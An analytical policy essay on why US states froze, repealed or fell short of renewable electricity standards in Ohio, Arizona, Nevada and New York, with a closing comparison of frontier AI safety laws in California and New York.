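In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged Larry Householder, the Speaker of the Ohio House, with running a bribery scheme. FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had paid about $60 million to a group that Householder secretly controlled. The money helped elect his allies, who made him Speaker, and then paid for the campaign to pass HB 6 and block a referendum on it. FirstEnergy admitted its part in 2021 and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

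The bribery case offers unusually clear evidence of how a company influenced a law. But FirstEnergy paid mainly for the nuclear subsidy, and the legislature had already frozen the renewable target in 2014 without any known bribery, so the case explains less about the target than it seems to. Columbia University's *Short Circuiting Policy book review* (2020) also points out that the rollbacks Stokes documents in Texas, Kansas and Arizona led to no indictments. Opponents were able to weaken targets through ordinary lobbying and campaign spending.

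The scandal led legislators to end the payments but not to restore the 12.5 percent target. They repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021. In April 2025 they passed HB 15, which ended the subsidies for coal and solar plants, by overwhelming margins, according to *Ohio lawmakers pass sweeping energy reform bill to encourage new power plants* (Pelzer, 2025). Many people wanted to stop paying for FirstEnergy's plants, but far fewer had a strong interest in a standard that by then required 8 percent.

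### Arizona's commission and its largest utility

The Arizona Corporation Commission, not the legislature, wrote Arizona's standard. The commission has five elected members, and the state constitution gives it the power to set rates for private utilities. In 2006 it required those utilities to get 15 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025 and let them recover the cost through a surcharge on bills. The commission presented the rule partly as protection against jumps in fuel prices like those that followed Hurricane Katrina. One of its Republican members was Kris Mayes, who later became a Democrat and the state's attorney general.

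Nearly a third of the renewable power had to come from small installations such as rooftop panels, which reduce a utility's sales. A household that generates 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year on its roof buys roughly that much less, so at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour the utility loses about $960 a year in revenue. In 2013 Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest utility, asked the commission to approve charges of $50 or more a month on new solar customers, but the commission allowed about $5.

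Two commission seats were open in 2014, and many people treated the election as a referendum on solar power. The Republican candidates, Tom Forese and Doug Little, beat two Democrats who accused the all-Republican commission of hostility to solar. Groups that did not disclose their donors spent heavily to help the Republicans. For years APS and its parent company, Pinnacle West, would not confirm that they had funded this spending, but in 2019 Pinnacle West acknowledged giving $10.7 million to political groups in the 2014 elections. In 2016 it openly spent about $4 million to support three Republicans for the commission.

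It costs less to seek influence over a commission than over a legislature, because three seats make a majority and few voters follow the races. The Associated Press (2020) called one of these elections a "little-watched battle". The companies that the commission regulates watch closely, because a single rate decision can be worth far more to them than a campaign costs.

Yet two of the candidates Pinnacle West supported in 2016, Bob Burns and Boyd Dunn, voted four years later for a clean energy rule much stricter than the 15 percent standard.

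### Fifty percent on the ballot in Arizona and Nevada

In November 2018, Arizona and Nevada voted on almost the same renewable electricity requirement. Each measure would have amended the state's constitution, and NextGen, a group founded by the California billionaire Tom Steyer, paid for most of the campaign for each.

| | Arizona: Proposition 127 | Nevada: Question 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 50 percent renewable by 2030 | 50 percent renewable by 2030 |
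| Spending in favor | About $24 million | About $10 million |
| Spending against | About $38 million | Very little |
| Largest utility | Opposed | Neutral |
| Vote in favor | 31 percent | 59 percent |
| Margin | Lost by 38 points | Won by 19 points |

Pinnacle West paid for nearly all of the campaign against Proposition 127. The campaign warned of much higher bills and argued that the added daytime solar power would force the Palo Verde nuclear plant, which APS partly owns, to close early. Nuclear power did not count towards the 50 percent target. Nevada has no nuclear plant, so opponents there could not have used that argument.

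The ballot wording also differed. The office of Arizona's Republican attorney general, Mark Brnovich, added a phrase to the official description saying the mandate would apply "irrespective of cost to consumers", while Nevada's question gave the percentage and dates without mentioning cost. Arizona's Republican legislature had also tried to limit the measure in advance, with a law that set fines of $100 to $5,000 for utilities that broke such a mandate.

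Nevada's utility, NV Energy, was more concerned with defeating Question 3, a measure on the same ballot that would have ended its monopoly. The company spent about $63 million opposing it. NV Energy had also promised to build several large solar projects if voters rejected Question 3, so campaigning against renewable power would have weakened its case.

Nevada was a somewhat more Democratic state, but party loyalty cannot explain the result in Arizona. On the same day, Arizonans elected a Democrat to the US Senate, and even the Democratic candidate for governor, who lost badly, got about 42 percent of the vote. Proposition 127 got only 31 percent, so many Democratic voters must have rejected it. The utility's campaign is the most likely reason, though it is impossible to tell from the vote alone how much was due to the spending and how much to the wording or the nuclear plant. California's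 voters had also rejected a 50 percent measure in 2008 when utilities campaigned against it.

Nevada's constitution requires voters to approve such an amendment twice, and they did so again in 2020. The legislature had already put 50 percent by 2030 into an ordinary law in 2019. No legislator voted against it, because the earlier ballot result and the utility's neutrality had left little disagreement.

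### A stricter rule that failed by one vote

After Proposition 127 lost, Arizona's commission worked on its own plan for 50 percent clean electricity by 2032 and 100 percent by 2050. Nuclear power would count, which removed the main objection APS had raised. In 2020 APS set itself a goal of 100 percent clean power by 2050.

In the autumn of 2020, the commission, which had four Republicans and one Democrat, approved the 100 percent requirement by 3 to 2. As that November's election results came in, a lawyer for solar companies said the requirement could be in danger if two Republican candidates won, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Corporation Commission Election Results Show Republicans Keeping Control*. Both won, and Burns and Dunn were leaving. Democrats gained a seat, reducing the Republican majority to 3 to 2, but the new commission had fewer supporters of the requirement.

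Arizona PBS's *Arizona Corporation Commission votes against new clean energy rules* (2021) reported that in May 2021 the commissioners rejected the rules the commission had backed the previous November. They briefly revived the plan with a slower timetable, then dropped it for good in January 2022. The outcome depended on which Republicans held the seats. Party control alone does not easily explain it, since the rules passed with more Republicans on the commission and failed with fewer. APS is also hard to blame, because it had chosen the same goal.

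Lea Márquez Peterson, a Republican commissioner who had opposed the requirement, supported the utilities' voluntary pledges but did not want the commission to enforce the transition, according to Canary Media's *Republicans sweep key utility regulator races in Arizona and Louisiana*. In August 2025 APS abandoned its voluntary 100 percent goal, extended the life of a large coal plant and planned more gas power to meet rising demand. A binding rule would have required APS to ask the commission for relief first.

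### The repeal of the 15 percent standard

Republicans won more seats in 2022, and in February 2024 the commission voted 4 to 1 to draft a repeal of the old standard. The election that November left the commission with no Democrats. In August 2025 it voted unanimously to go ahead with the repeal, and it approved the repeal on March 4, 2026.

Barbose lists Arizona's standard as repealed in data current to April 2026, but its legal status is in dispute. At the end of March, Attorney General Mayes, who had helped write the standard twenty years earlier, asked the Corporation Commission for a rehearing. The commission had voted before anyone finished the required economic analysis, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Challenges Corporation Commission's Repeal of Renewable Energy Standards*. The attorney general also checks the form and legal basis of such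 rules before they take effect, and in May Mayes refused to approve the repeal.

The commission told its lawyers to look for ways to enforce its decision. Its general counsel argues that the Arizona Supreme Court settled the matter more than thirty years ago by holding that an attorney general cannot reject the commission's ratemaking rules, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC to Explore Options After Disapproval of Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff* (2026). The dispute depends partly on whether a renewable standard counts as ratemaking. In 2011 a state appeals court upheld the standard against a conservative legal challenge by treating it as an exercise of the commission's ratemaking power, and that reasoning may now help the commission repeal it.

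### Were the standards too expensive, or no longer needed?

The commissioners had a serious case for repeal. Arizona's private utilities had collected more than $2.3 billion in renewable surcharges since 2006 and spent over $779 million of it on customer incentives, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Votes to Eliminate Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff (REST) Rules* (2026). The commission's best example is Solana, a solar plant whose power APS agreed to buy for 30 years. APS had paid $1.125 billion for the power, and about a quarter of that ($274.3 million) was above market value. The contract has at least 17 years to run.

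The surcharge total does not measure what customers lost, because the money also bought electricity and equipment that replaced some other spending. Solana is a better guide, but it is an unusually expensive plant and does not represent every contract. In a June 2026 press release, the commission's chair, Nick Myers, claimed that customers had overpaid by almost $4 billion. That is well above what the utilities had collected in surcharges, and Myers gave no breakdown.

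Repealing the standard will not recover these costs, because utilities still have to honor their contracts and can still charge customers for them. Spector reports in *Arizona cuts key renewables policy as clean energy market takes off* that the commission's own economic statement lists only "some marginal savings" from less paperwork. New solar plants and batteries now compete well on price, so the standard was unlikely to force a utility into another contract like Solana's.

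The other argument for repeal was that the standard had achieved its purpose. Utilities had met the 15 percent target, and Arizona ranked second among the states for solar and battery construction in 2025. This argument is largely right about recent construction, but it weakens the argument about cost, because if the rule no longer made utilities buy anything they did not already want, keeping it would have cost customers little.

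As in Texas, a standard that utilities have already met still sets a minimum, which can constrain them later if the renewable share falls. Solar power generates about 16 percent of Arizona's electricity. If demand grew by 40 percent and gas plants supplied all of the growth, solar's share would fall to about 11 percent. APS has received requests to connect 30 gigawatts of data centers, more than three times its record peak demand of 8.5 gigawatts. Most of those data centers may never open, but APS is already planning a 2-gigawatt gas plant, and the standard could have begun to constrain the company again.

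In Ohio, the cost argument was weaker for renewable power than for the law as a whole, because efficiency programs made up most of the charges that HB 6 removed. Those programs reduced customers' electricity use, a saving that sponsors left out when they compared the old and new charges. HB 6 also made customers cover losses at a coal plant in Indiana, which a legislature worried mainly about electricity bills would not have done.

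### Three more reversals

Kansas required utilities to have renewable capacity equal to 20 percent of peak demand by 2020. Conservative groups and Koch Industries, an oil and manufacturing company based in Wichita, campaigned for repeal, and in 2015 the legislature turned the requirement into a voluntary goal. Wind developers accepted this in return for an end to a proposed tax on their output, which could have cost them a lot, while the requirement was worth little to them because utilities had already met it. West Virginia's 2009 law did little to build a renewable industry, because utilities could meet its 25 percent target with gas and some kinds of coal power. Parinandi, Hoose and Sohn (2024), in *Pro-Carbon Policymaking in Renewable Portfolio Standards*, found that states with high coal production adopted such provisions to protect the industry from possible federal rules. Republicans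 won West Virginia's legislature in 2014, and the state repealed the law a few months later with hardly any opposition. Montana had already reached its 15 percent target when it repealed its standard in 2021, the year a Republican governor replaced a Democrat.

Only Kansas fits Stokes's account of opponents who organized against a law over several years, and even there utilities did not lead the campaign. West Virginia's law protected coal companies from the start, so they had little to learn. In Montana, the change of governor seems enough to explain the repeal.

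Stokes's own classification of states also changed. A 2014 conference paper, *Renewable Energy Policy Implementation and Retrenchment in US States*, grouped Texas with California as states whose policies had ratcheted up. Stokes's dissertation named Kansas among the states that had resisted attempts to weaken their laws, but Kansas made its standard voluntary the same year the dissertation appeared. Stokes's 2020 book treated both Texas and Kansas as examples of rollback. A state that looks secure may not yet have faced a strong enough attack, so it is hard to use the theory to predict where the next reversal will happen.

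Republicans controlled at least one house of the legislature, or the commission, at every reversal described here. Stokes thinks fossil fuel companies and utilities largely created this division between the parties, which would make party control part of the explanation. But if any Republican vote against a standard counts as company influence, almost no reversal could count against the theory. The Ohio evidence avoids this problem because it includes payments, dates and a named beneficiary. There is no comparable evidence for Arizona's 2026 repeal. None of the five commissioners who voted for it had won their seats in the 2014 or 2016 elections, when Pinnacle West spent its millions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"* calls the book's framework rich in detail but "at times a bit Manichean". Arizona supports that criticism, because APS opposed solar power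 in 2014 and 2018, had its own clean-power goal in 2020, and dropped that goal when demand rose.

### What was different in California

Whether a company owns the plants that a standard displaces seems to explain its behavior better than whether it is a utility. California's large utilities had sold most of their fossil-fuel plants in the late 1990s, so when they signed a renewable contract, much of the lost business belonged to other companies such as Calpine, which opposed the 2006 increase. FirstEnergy owned plants that lost money when the market price fell. Regulators allowed APS to earn a return on plants it owned, so electricity from a customer's roof or another company's solar farm could reduce its opportunities to invest.

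The size of the renewable industry helps explain Ohio but not Arizona. Ohio had too few wind companies to stop the freeze. Arizona had one of the country's largest solar industries by 2026 but still repealed its standard. California kept raising its target, so developers could expect new contracts from the next increase, whereas Arizona's final target had stayed at 15 percent for twenty years. The head of Arizona's solar trade association argued against the repeal but also called the standard "tiny" and "anemic". As in Texas, a large industry had little to lose when an old target disappeared. Ending the increases does not protect a standard from repeal, because the companies that once depended on it either leave or find other reasons to build.

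Democrats controlled California's legislature throughout, and even its Republican governor supported higher targets. Ohio's standard lost similar political support in 2010, before the requirement had reached 2 percent. Republican votes for the standard in 2008 did not protect it, because the party's position changed and many of the people who had made the original bargain left office.

Targets set by statute in Ohio, Kansas, West Virginia and Montana were no safer than those set by commission rule. But fewer people had to change their minds in Arizona. One vote decided the 100 percent rule, whereas Ohio's HB 6 needed majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature. A commission can also act when a legislature will not, which is how Arizona got its standard.

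Arizona may now test this difference again. In November 2026, voters re-elected Mayes and Democrats won two seats on the commission, according to *Democrats break up all-Republican majority on Corporation Commission* (Priest, 2026). Republicans will keep the other three. *Energy and Water Issues Propel Democrats to Victory in Arizona* (Myskow, 2026) reported that Democrats will also control the governorship and both legislative chambers for the first time in 60 years. The legislature could try to pass its own standard, but the commission would probably argue that the constitution leaves that decision to the commissioners.

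## New York: targets that construction did not keep up with

New York has raised its renewable target three times, and state law still requires 70 percent renewable electricity in 2030. Unlike Ohio and Arizona, it never froze or repealed its target. But renewable sources met only 23.2 percent of customers' demand in 2023, according to RTO Insider's *New York Clean Energy Standard (CES)*. Democrats have held the governorship and both legislative chambers since 2019, so a hostile majority cannot explain the shortfall. In May 2026 they delayed part of the state's wider climate law.

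### Four targets in fifteen years

The Public Service Commission, whose members the governor appoints, set the state's first renewable electricity standard by order in 2004. Renewable sources already supplied about 19 percent of New York's electricity, mostly from large hydroelectric plants on the Niagara and St. Lawrence rivers.

| Year | Who decided | Target | Years allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Commission | 25 percent by 2013 | 9 |
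| 2010 | Commission | 30 percent by 2015 | 5 |
| 2016 | Commission | 50 percent by 2030 | 14 |
| 2019 | Legislature | 70 percent by 2030 | 11 |
| 2019 | Legislature | Zero-emission power by 2040 | 21 |

When the commission chose the 50 percent target, renewables supplied only about a quarter of the state's power, which was still short of the previous target. The 2023 figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones, and river flows vary from year to year, but the share had clearly grown very little in two decades. To reach 70 percent in 2030, it would have to rise by 6.7 percentage points a year from 2023. The amended state laws that Davies studied in 2011 required an average rise of 1.74 points a year.

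The 2019 targets are part of the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act. The act's electricity section, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Establishment of a renewable energy program*, also calls for 9 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2035, 6 gigawatts of solar by 2025 and 3 gigawatts of storage by 2030. It sets no required percentage for any year before 2030.

The act does not define "zero emissions" either. In 2021 power producers and labor unions asked the commission to decide which technologies qualify. More than four years later it had not decided, according to IPPNY's *Comments of Independent Power Producers of New York, Inc* (2026). IPPNY, a trade association whose members generate most of the state's electricity, wants plants that burn hydrogen or capture their carbon to count.

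A state agency, the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA), does most of the buying. It holds auctions and signs long-term contracts for the renewable energy certificates that new plants will produce, and electricity customers cover the cost. NYSERDA pays for certificates only once a plant generates power. A contract for an unbuilt wind farm therefore adds nothing to bills, so the state can sign many contracts before customers notice the cost.

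### Contracts without power plants

The commission's review found that plants running or under contract would generate 73,292 gigawatt-hours in 2030, 41,145 less than the target requires, according to Hodgson Russ' *Public Service Commission Adopts Biennial Review as Final*. Those figures imply total demand of about 163,500 gigawatt-hours, and the plants would cover 45 percent of it if developers finish everything they have agreed to build.

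Camacho (2024), in *Majority of states close to hitting renewable targets, DOE lab says*, reported that 90 percent of states with a standard were meeting their current targets or narrowly missing them. The exceptions were New York, Illinois and Delaware. Delaware fell short because its compliance fee was low, while New York and Illinois had many contracted projects still in development.

A developer who wins a contract agrees to a price, then spends years getting permits, a grid connection and financing. After 2021, inflation and higher interest rates made many of the agreed prices too low. In 2023, developers of offshore wind farms and dozens of onshore projects asked the commission to raise their prices. It refused, and many developers gave up their contracts.

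Two of the offshore projects, Sunrise Wind and Empire Wind, won new contracts in 2024 at an average of about $150 per megawatt-hour, up from between $110 and $120. Three others, with about 4,000 megawatts between them, collapsed that spring after the manufacturer dropped the large turbine they had planned to use. In 2025 the federal government ordered Empire Wind to stop construction, but lifted the order a month later.

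At the end of 2025, New York had one offshore wind farm running and two under construction, according to Empire Report's *50 Years of Energy Leadership and Planning Continues*. The three total about 1,900 megawatts, roughly a fifth of what the law requires by 2035. The state's energy plan, adopted that December, projects that New York will miss that requirement, according to Best Law Firms' *2025 New York State Energy Plan*.

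New York's best sites for wind and large solar farms are upstate or at sea, while much of the demand is in and around New York City. Texas dealt with a similar problem by ordering power lines before developers had built the wind farms. Mondaq's *Citing Change in Federal Policy New York State Terminates Offshore Wind Transmission* describes how New York's commission started to plan lines for offshore wind but ended the process, citing federal policy. This saved customers from paying for cables that might have carried nothing, but it left future offshore projects with no planned line to connect to. Another large line, the Champlain Hudson Power Express, did go ahead and will carry hydropower from Quebec, supplying about 20 percent of the city's electricity.

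Small solar projects did much better. New York reached its 6-gigawatt goal a year early, mainly with rooftop panels and modest solar farms that connect to local power lines. These projects don't need a new port or a transmission line across the state, and a developer who loses one project can move on to the next.

The state's grid operator also expects demand to rise by 50 to 90 percent over 20 years. Because the target is a percentage, every additional 10,000 gigawatt-hours of demand requires another 7,000 of renewable power. Since 2019, plants with 4,315 megawatts of capacity have closed, and developers have added only 2,274. In June 2026 the operator reported a solar record of 5.6 gigawatts and the "narrowest reliability margins in recent years" (DiGangi, 2026, *New York hits 5.6 GW hourly solar generation record*).

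Data centers could widen the gap. New York has paused new ones, and a bill now on hold would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complains that presenters at the commission's October 2026 conference assumed fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035 or 2040 (readMedia, 2026, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul*).

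The commission's modeling suggests that New York could reach 70 percent in 2033, or "much later" in the decade if outside factors limit construction. Two members of the state's Climate Action Council cite these dates in Empire Report's *Balancing Ambition with Reality* to argue that the commission should reconsider the deadlines.

King (2026) reports in *Banned from owning power plants, NY utilities now want to build solar* that New York's utilities, which generally may not own power plants, have offered to help by building wind and solar farms, and that the commission is considering it. A utility that earned a return on its own wind farms would have a reason to support higher targets. The independent producers would face a new competitor, and IPPNY wants the commission to keep the restriction.

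### What do the standards add to bills?

Barbose's average of about 5 percent of retail bills measures what suppliers pay because of the standards. In states with competing retailers, he adds up their spending on certificates and alternative compliance payments. In states with monopoly utilities, he relies on estimates by utilities and regulators, who use different methods to compare the cost of renewable contracts with what other power would have cost. For New York, he uses NYSERDA's spending on its clean electricity and solar programs.

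These certificate payments are only part of a standard's effect on prices. Customers may also pay for new transmission lines and for gas plants that run less often but must stay available. But wind and solar farms can lower the wholesale price of power by displacing expensive plants.

In a 2019 working paper, the economists Michael Greenstone and Ishan Nath tried to capture the whole effect by comparing retail price changes in states that did and did not adopt a standard, rather than adding up payments. Prices were 11 percent higher (1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour) seven years after adoption and 17 percent higher (2.0 cents) after twelve. They suggest that the additional cost comes from transmission, backing up intermittent power, and older plants that close early while customers are still paying for them.

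Their method can pick up costs that Barbose's cannot, but it can also pick up anything else that raised prices in the same states. The size of the result is a reason for caution. After seven years, the standards had increased the required renewable share by only 1.8 percentage points beyond what already existed. Spread over that additional power, the price increase comes to 72 cents per kilowatt-hour:

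1.3 cents ÷ 0.018 = 72 cents

Even power from New York's new offshore wind contracts costs about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Transmission and backup would have to cost several times as much as the wind farms to make up the difference. Many of the states that adopted standards also opened their electricity markets to competition, charged customers for efficiency programs or put a price on carbon, and the effects of these policies are hard to separate. Barbose's 5 percent is probably the better estimate of the standards' direct cost, though it may understate the total.

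New Yorkers are having a similar argument. Empire Center's *It Is Time to Rethink New York's Renewable Energy Mandates* points out that the state's electricity prices are high and have risen sharply since the 2019 law. Environmental groups blame the affordability crisis on spikes in fossil fuel prices, according to the New York League of Conservation Voters' *Environmental Leaders Urge New York's Public Service Commission to Reject Effort*.

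The environmental groups have the stronger case about recent bills, because customers do not pay for certificates from plants that don't exist. Even IPPNY, which does not defend the targets, blames inflation, interest rates and the price of natural gas for much of the increase. But it also argues that the 2040 deadline could discourage companies from rebuilding old gas plants. A company that rebuilt one in 2030 might have only ten years to recover its money, and if it doesn't rebuild, customers depend on older plants that burn more fuel. An estimate based on certificates would not include this effect, which is plausible, but IPPNY gives no figure for it.

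If New York filled the 41,145 gigawatt-hour gap with certificates at $25 each, customers would pay about $1 billion a year, or 0.63 cents for every kilowatt-hour sold in the state. Offshore wind would probably cost considerably more. Customers have not yet paid for any of this because of the delays.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The 2019 act also limits greenhouse gas emissions from the whole economy, including cars and heating. It required the Department of Environmental Conservation to issue rules by 2024 to enforce those limits, but the department missed the deadline. In late 2025 a state court ordered the department to issue the rules by early 2026 unless the legislature changed the law, according to ESG Today's *New York Governor Signs Law Pushing Back State Climate Goals*. The state appealed, which suspended the order.

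Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, chose to change the law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on May 26, 2026, as part of the state budget. She called them a "necessity" for balancing climate goals with affordability, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*, and also blamed the Trump administration's attacks on renewable power. The table compares the original act with the enacted text, which the New York State Senate publishes.

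| Provision | 2019 act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the emissions rules | 2024 | December 31, 2028 |
| First cut the rules must aim for | 40 percent below 1990 by 2030 | 60 percent below 1990 by 2040, "to the maximum extent feasible and cost effective" |
| Emissions limit for 2050 | 85 percent below 1990 | No change |
| Period for comparing gases with carbon dioxide | 20 years | 100 years |
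| Emissions from producing imported fossil fuels outside the state | Count | Do not count |
| Renewable electricity in 2030 | 70 percent | No change |
| Electricity system in 2040 | Zero emissions | No change |

The change of period matters mainly for methane, the main component of natural gas, which traps a lot of heat but breaks down fairly quickly. A ton of leaked methane causes about 80 times as much warming as a ton of carbon dioxide over 20 years and about 30 times as much over 100 years. The state's official emissions will therefore fall even if the same amount of gas leaks.

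The amendments leave the 2030 emissions limit in the act (New York State Senate, *Statewide greenhouse gas emissions limits*), but the department's rules now have to ensure compliance only with the 2050 limit. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner describes the 2030 milestone as effectively jettisoned, which is fair.

The amendments do not change the electricity targets, which are in a different statute, the Public Service Law. The New York State Assembly's *A10008 Summary*, the official description of the whole budget bill, mentions no change to them either. Barbose lists New York among the states with major revisions, saying it eliminated the economy-wide targets on which its electricity standards rest. That overstates the change, because the enacted text keeps the 2050 limit and both electricity targets.

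The commission has some power to relax the electricity program by itself. After a hearing, it may temporarily suspend or modify the program's obligations if it finds that the program impedes safe and adequate service or is likely to impair existing agreements. It may also do so if the program has caused a significant rise in unpaid bills or disconnections, but not because of higher prices alone.

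In January 2026 a coalition of business groups asked the commission to hold such a hearing. Environmental groups replied that the commission has no authority to change targets set by law. The wording partly supports them, because the clause on suspension mentions only "obligations", whereas an earlier clause let the commission modify "the targets" while it was designing the program. The practical difference may be small, because if the commission suspended the obligations until after 2030, the 70 percent target would still be law but nobody would have to meet it.

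### Near deadlines gave way first

Legislators in other states have also been more willing to relax requirements that were about to take effect than distant ones. North Carolina removed the 2030 interim target for its main utility, Duke Energy, but kept the 2050 target, and New Jersey's freeze applied only to 2026. Maine, meanwhile, created a new category that includes nuclear power when it extended its renewable targets.

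When Connecticut cut its main requirement, it also stopped counting power from landfill gas and some biomass plants, so wind and solar developers lost less than they would have from the lower percentage alone.

Barbose counts only 16 of the 187 bills since January 2025 as enacted, and one of these appears to be Arizona's repeal, which regulators carried out. Ten of the 16 made minor revisions, for example to the rules on banking certificates. Existing targets are therefore hard to repeal, but also hard to raise.

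Party control explains these changes less well than it explained the reversals in Ohio and Arizona. In North Carolina a Republican legislature overrode a Democratic governor's veto, but Democrats controlled the governments of New York, Connecticut and New Jersey. Those three states had high electricity prices, which give legislators of either party reason to worry.

Timing helps explain why the same party can adopt a target and later retreat from it. In 2019 a New York legislator could vote for a 70 percent target and take credit immediately. The costs would come in the late 2020s, when officials would have to approve particular power lines and add the cost of particular wind farms to customers' bills. By then many of the legislators would have left, and those who remained would face voters who cared more about their current bills than about a promise made years earlier.

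New York's 70 percent target is still law with four years to go, but keeping it has required very little of anyone. No supplier faces a large penalty if the state as a whole falls short. *New York defers on renewable targets* (French, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the commission declined to delay the target officially, even though it was out of reach. The legislature did change the 2030 emissions limit, which was backed by a court order.

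Progressive candidates in the 2026 primaries attacked Democratic legislators over the amendments (French, 2026, *New York climate law rollback sparks attacks on incumbents*). Hochul defended her record by pointing to the growth of solar power, a major new transmission line and plans for more nuclear power (Colman, 2026, *NY governor*).

Policy feedback was weak in New York because so many of the planned projects had not been built. An unbuilt wind farm pays no rent to farmers and no taxes to schools, and employs hardly anyone who might lobby for the next target. Small solar companies had built what the law required, and they fared better. Their trade association, NYSEIA, opposed the business groups' petition in its *Comments on Petition to Suspend or Modify the Renewable Energy Program* (2026), and the same budget that weakened the climate law required the commission to speed up grid connections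 for small projects. The industry's influence may not be the only reason for that requirement, since faster connections also appeal to politicians who want cheaper power.

California also missed its first deadline, but its next law set interim targets that made utilities sign contracts early. New York's statute sets no specific requirement before 2030, so the state could fall far behind without yet missing a legal deadline.

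## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

A renewable standard contains a percentage, so anyone can see when a state raises it, but frontier AI laws have no such number. A legislature can tighten one by covering more companies, shortening deadlines, raising penalties or requiring outside auditors, and it can loosen other parts at the same time. New York did both in March 2026, three months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's first AI safety law.

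Three states have enacted laws on frontier models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The strictest measures are proposals that California legislators introduced on December 7, 2026. Neither chamber has voted on them.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was Senate Bill (SB) 1047, by Democratic senator Scott Wiener. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. The bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

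The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic won some amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

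The narrow coverage was probably not the main obstacle, although that objection was an argument for a broader law. The law Newsom signed a year later kept the computation threshold but left out the audits and the shutdown requirement.

### SB 53: publish a plan and report incidents

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose another approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's June 2025 report outlined what became known as "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) explains that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait, and that a disclosure law gives them evidence for writing the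 next law.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. The Senate's vote of 37 to 0 is poor evidence of support for the final law, because senators voted on a narrower bill. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the bill's subjects as whistleblowers, foundation models and a public computing project called CalCompute. The Assembly later turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

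The law has two tiers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties. It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that happens in certain ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

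All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who report dangers.

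*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the missing safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. The industry was divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, while trade groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European commitments in place of the state's rules. The final law allows a similar substitution only for incident reports, and only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action and two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

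SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to advise legislators on changing the law's scope as the technology develops, starting in 2027 according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators have not waited for that advice, and one of the December 2026 bills would change both the computation and size thresholds.

### New York copies California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the summer of 2025, before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The table follows the comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

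| Provision | Signed in December 2025 | After the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $5 million in computing costs on one frontier model and $100 million in total | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
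| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Annual third-party audit | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
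| Registration and fee | Not required | Required for large developers |

The audit was probably the largest loss, because without one the state depends mainly on the developer's own account of whether it follows its framework. The amendments also removed the only rule that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Penalties fell by 90 percent, with the maximum for a first violation dropping from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, that is a drop from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent. For a company with $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01 percent of revenue, and the company would worry more about a public finding that it broke the law than about the fine.

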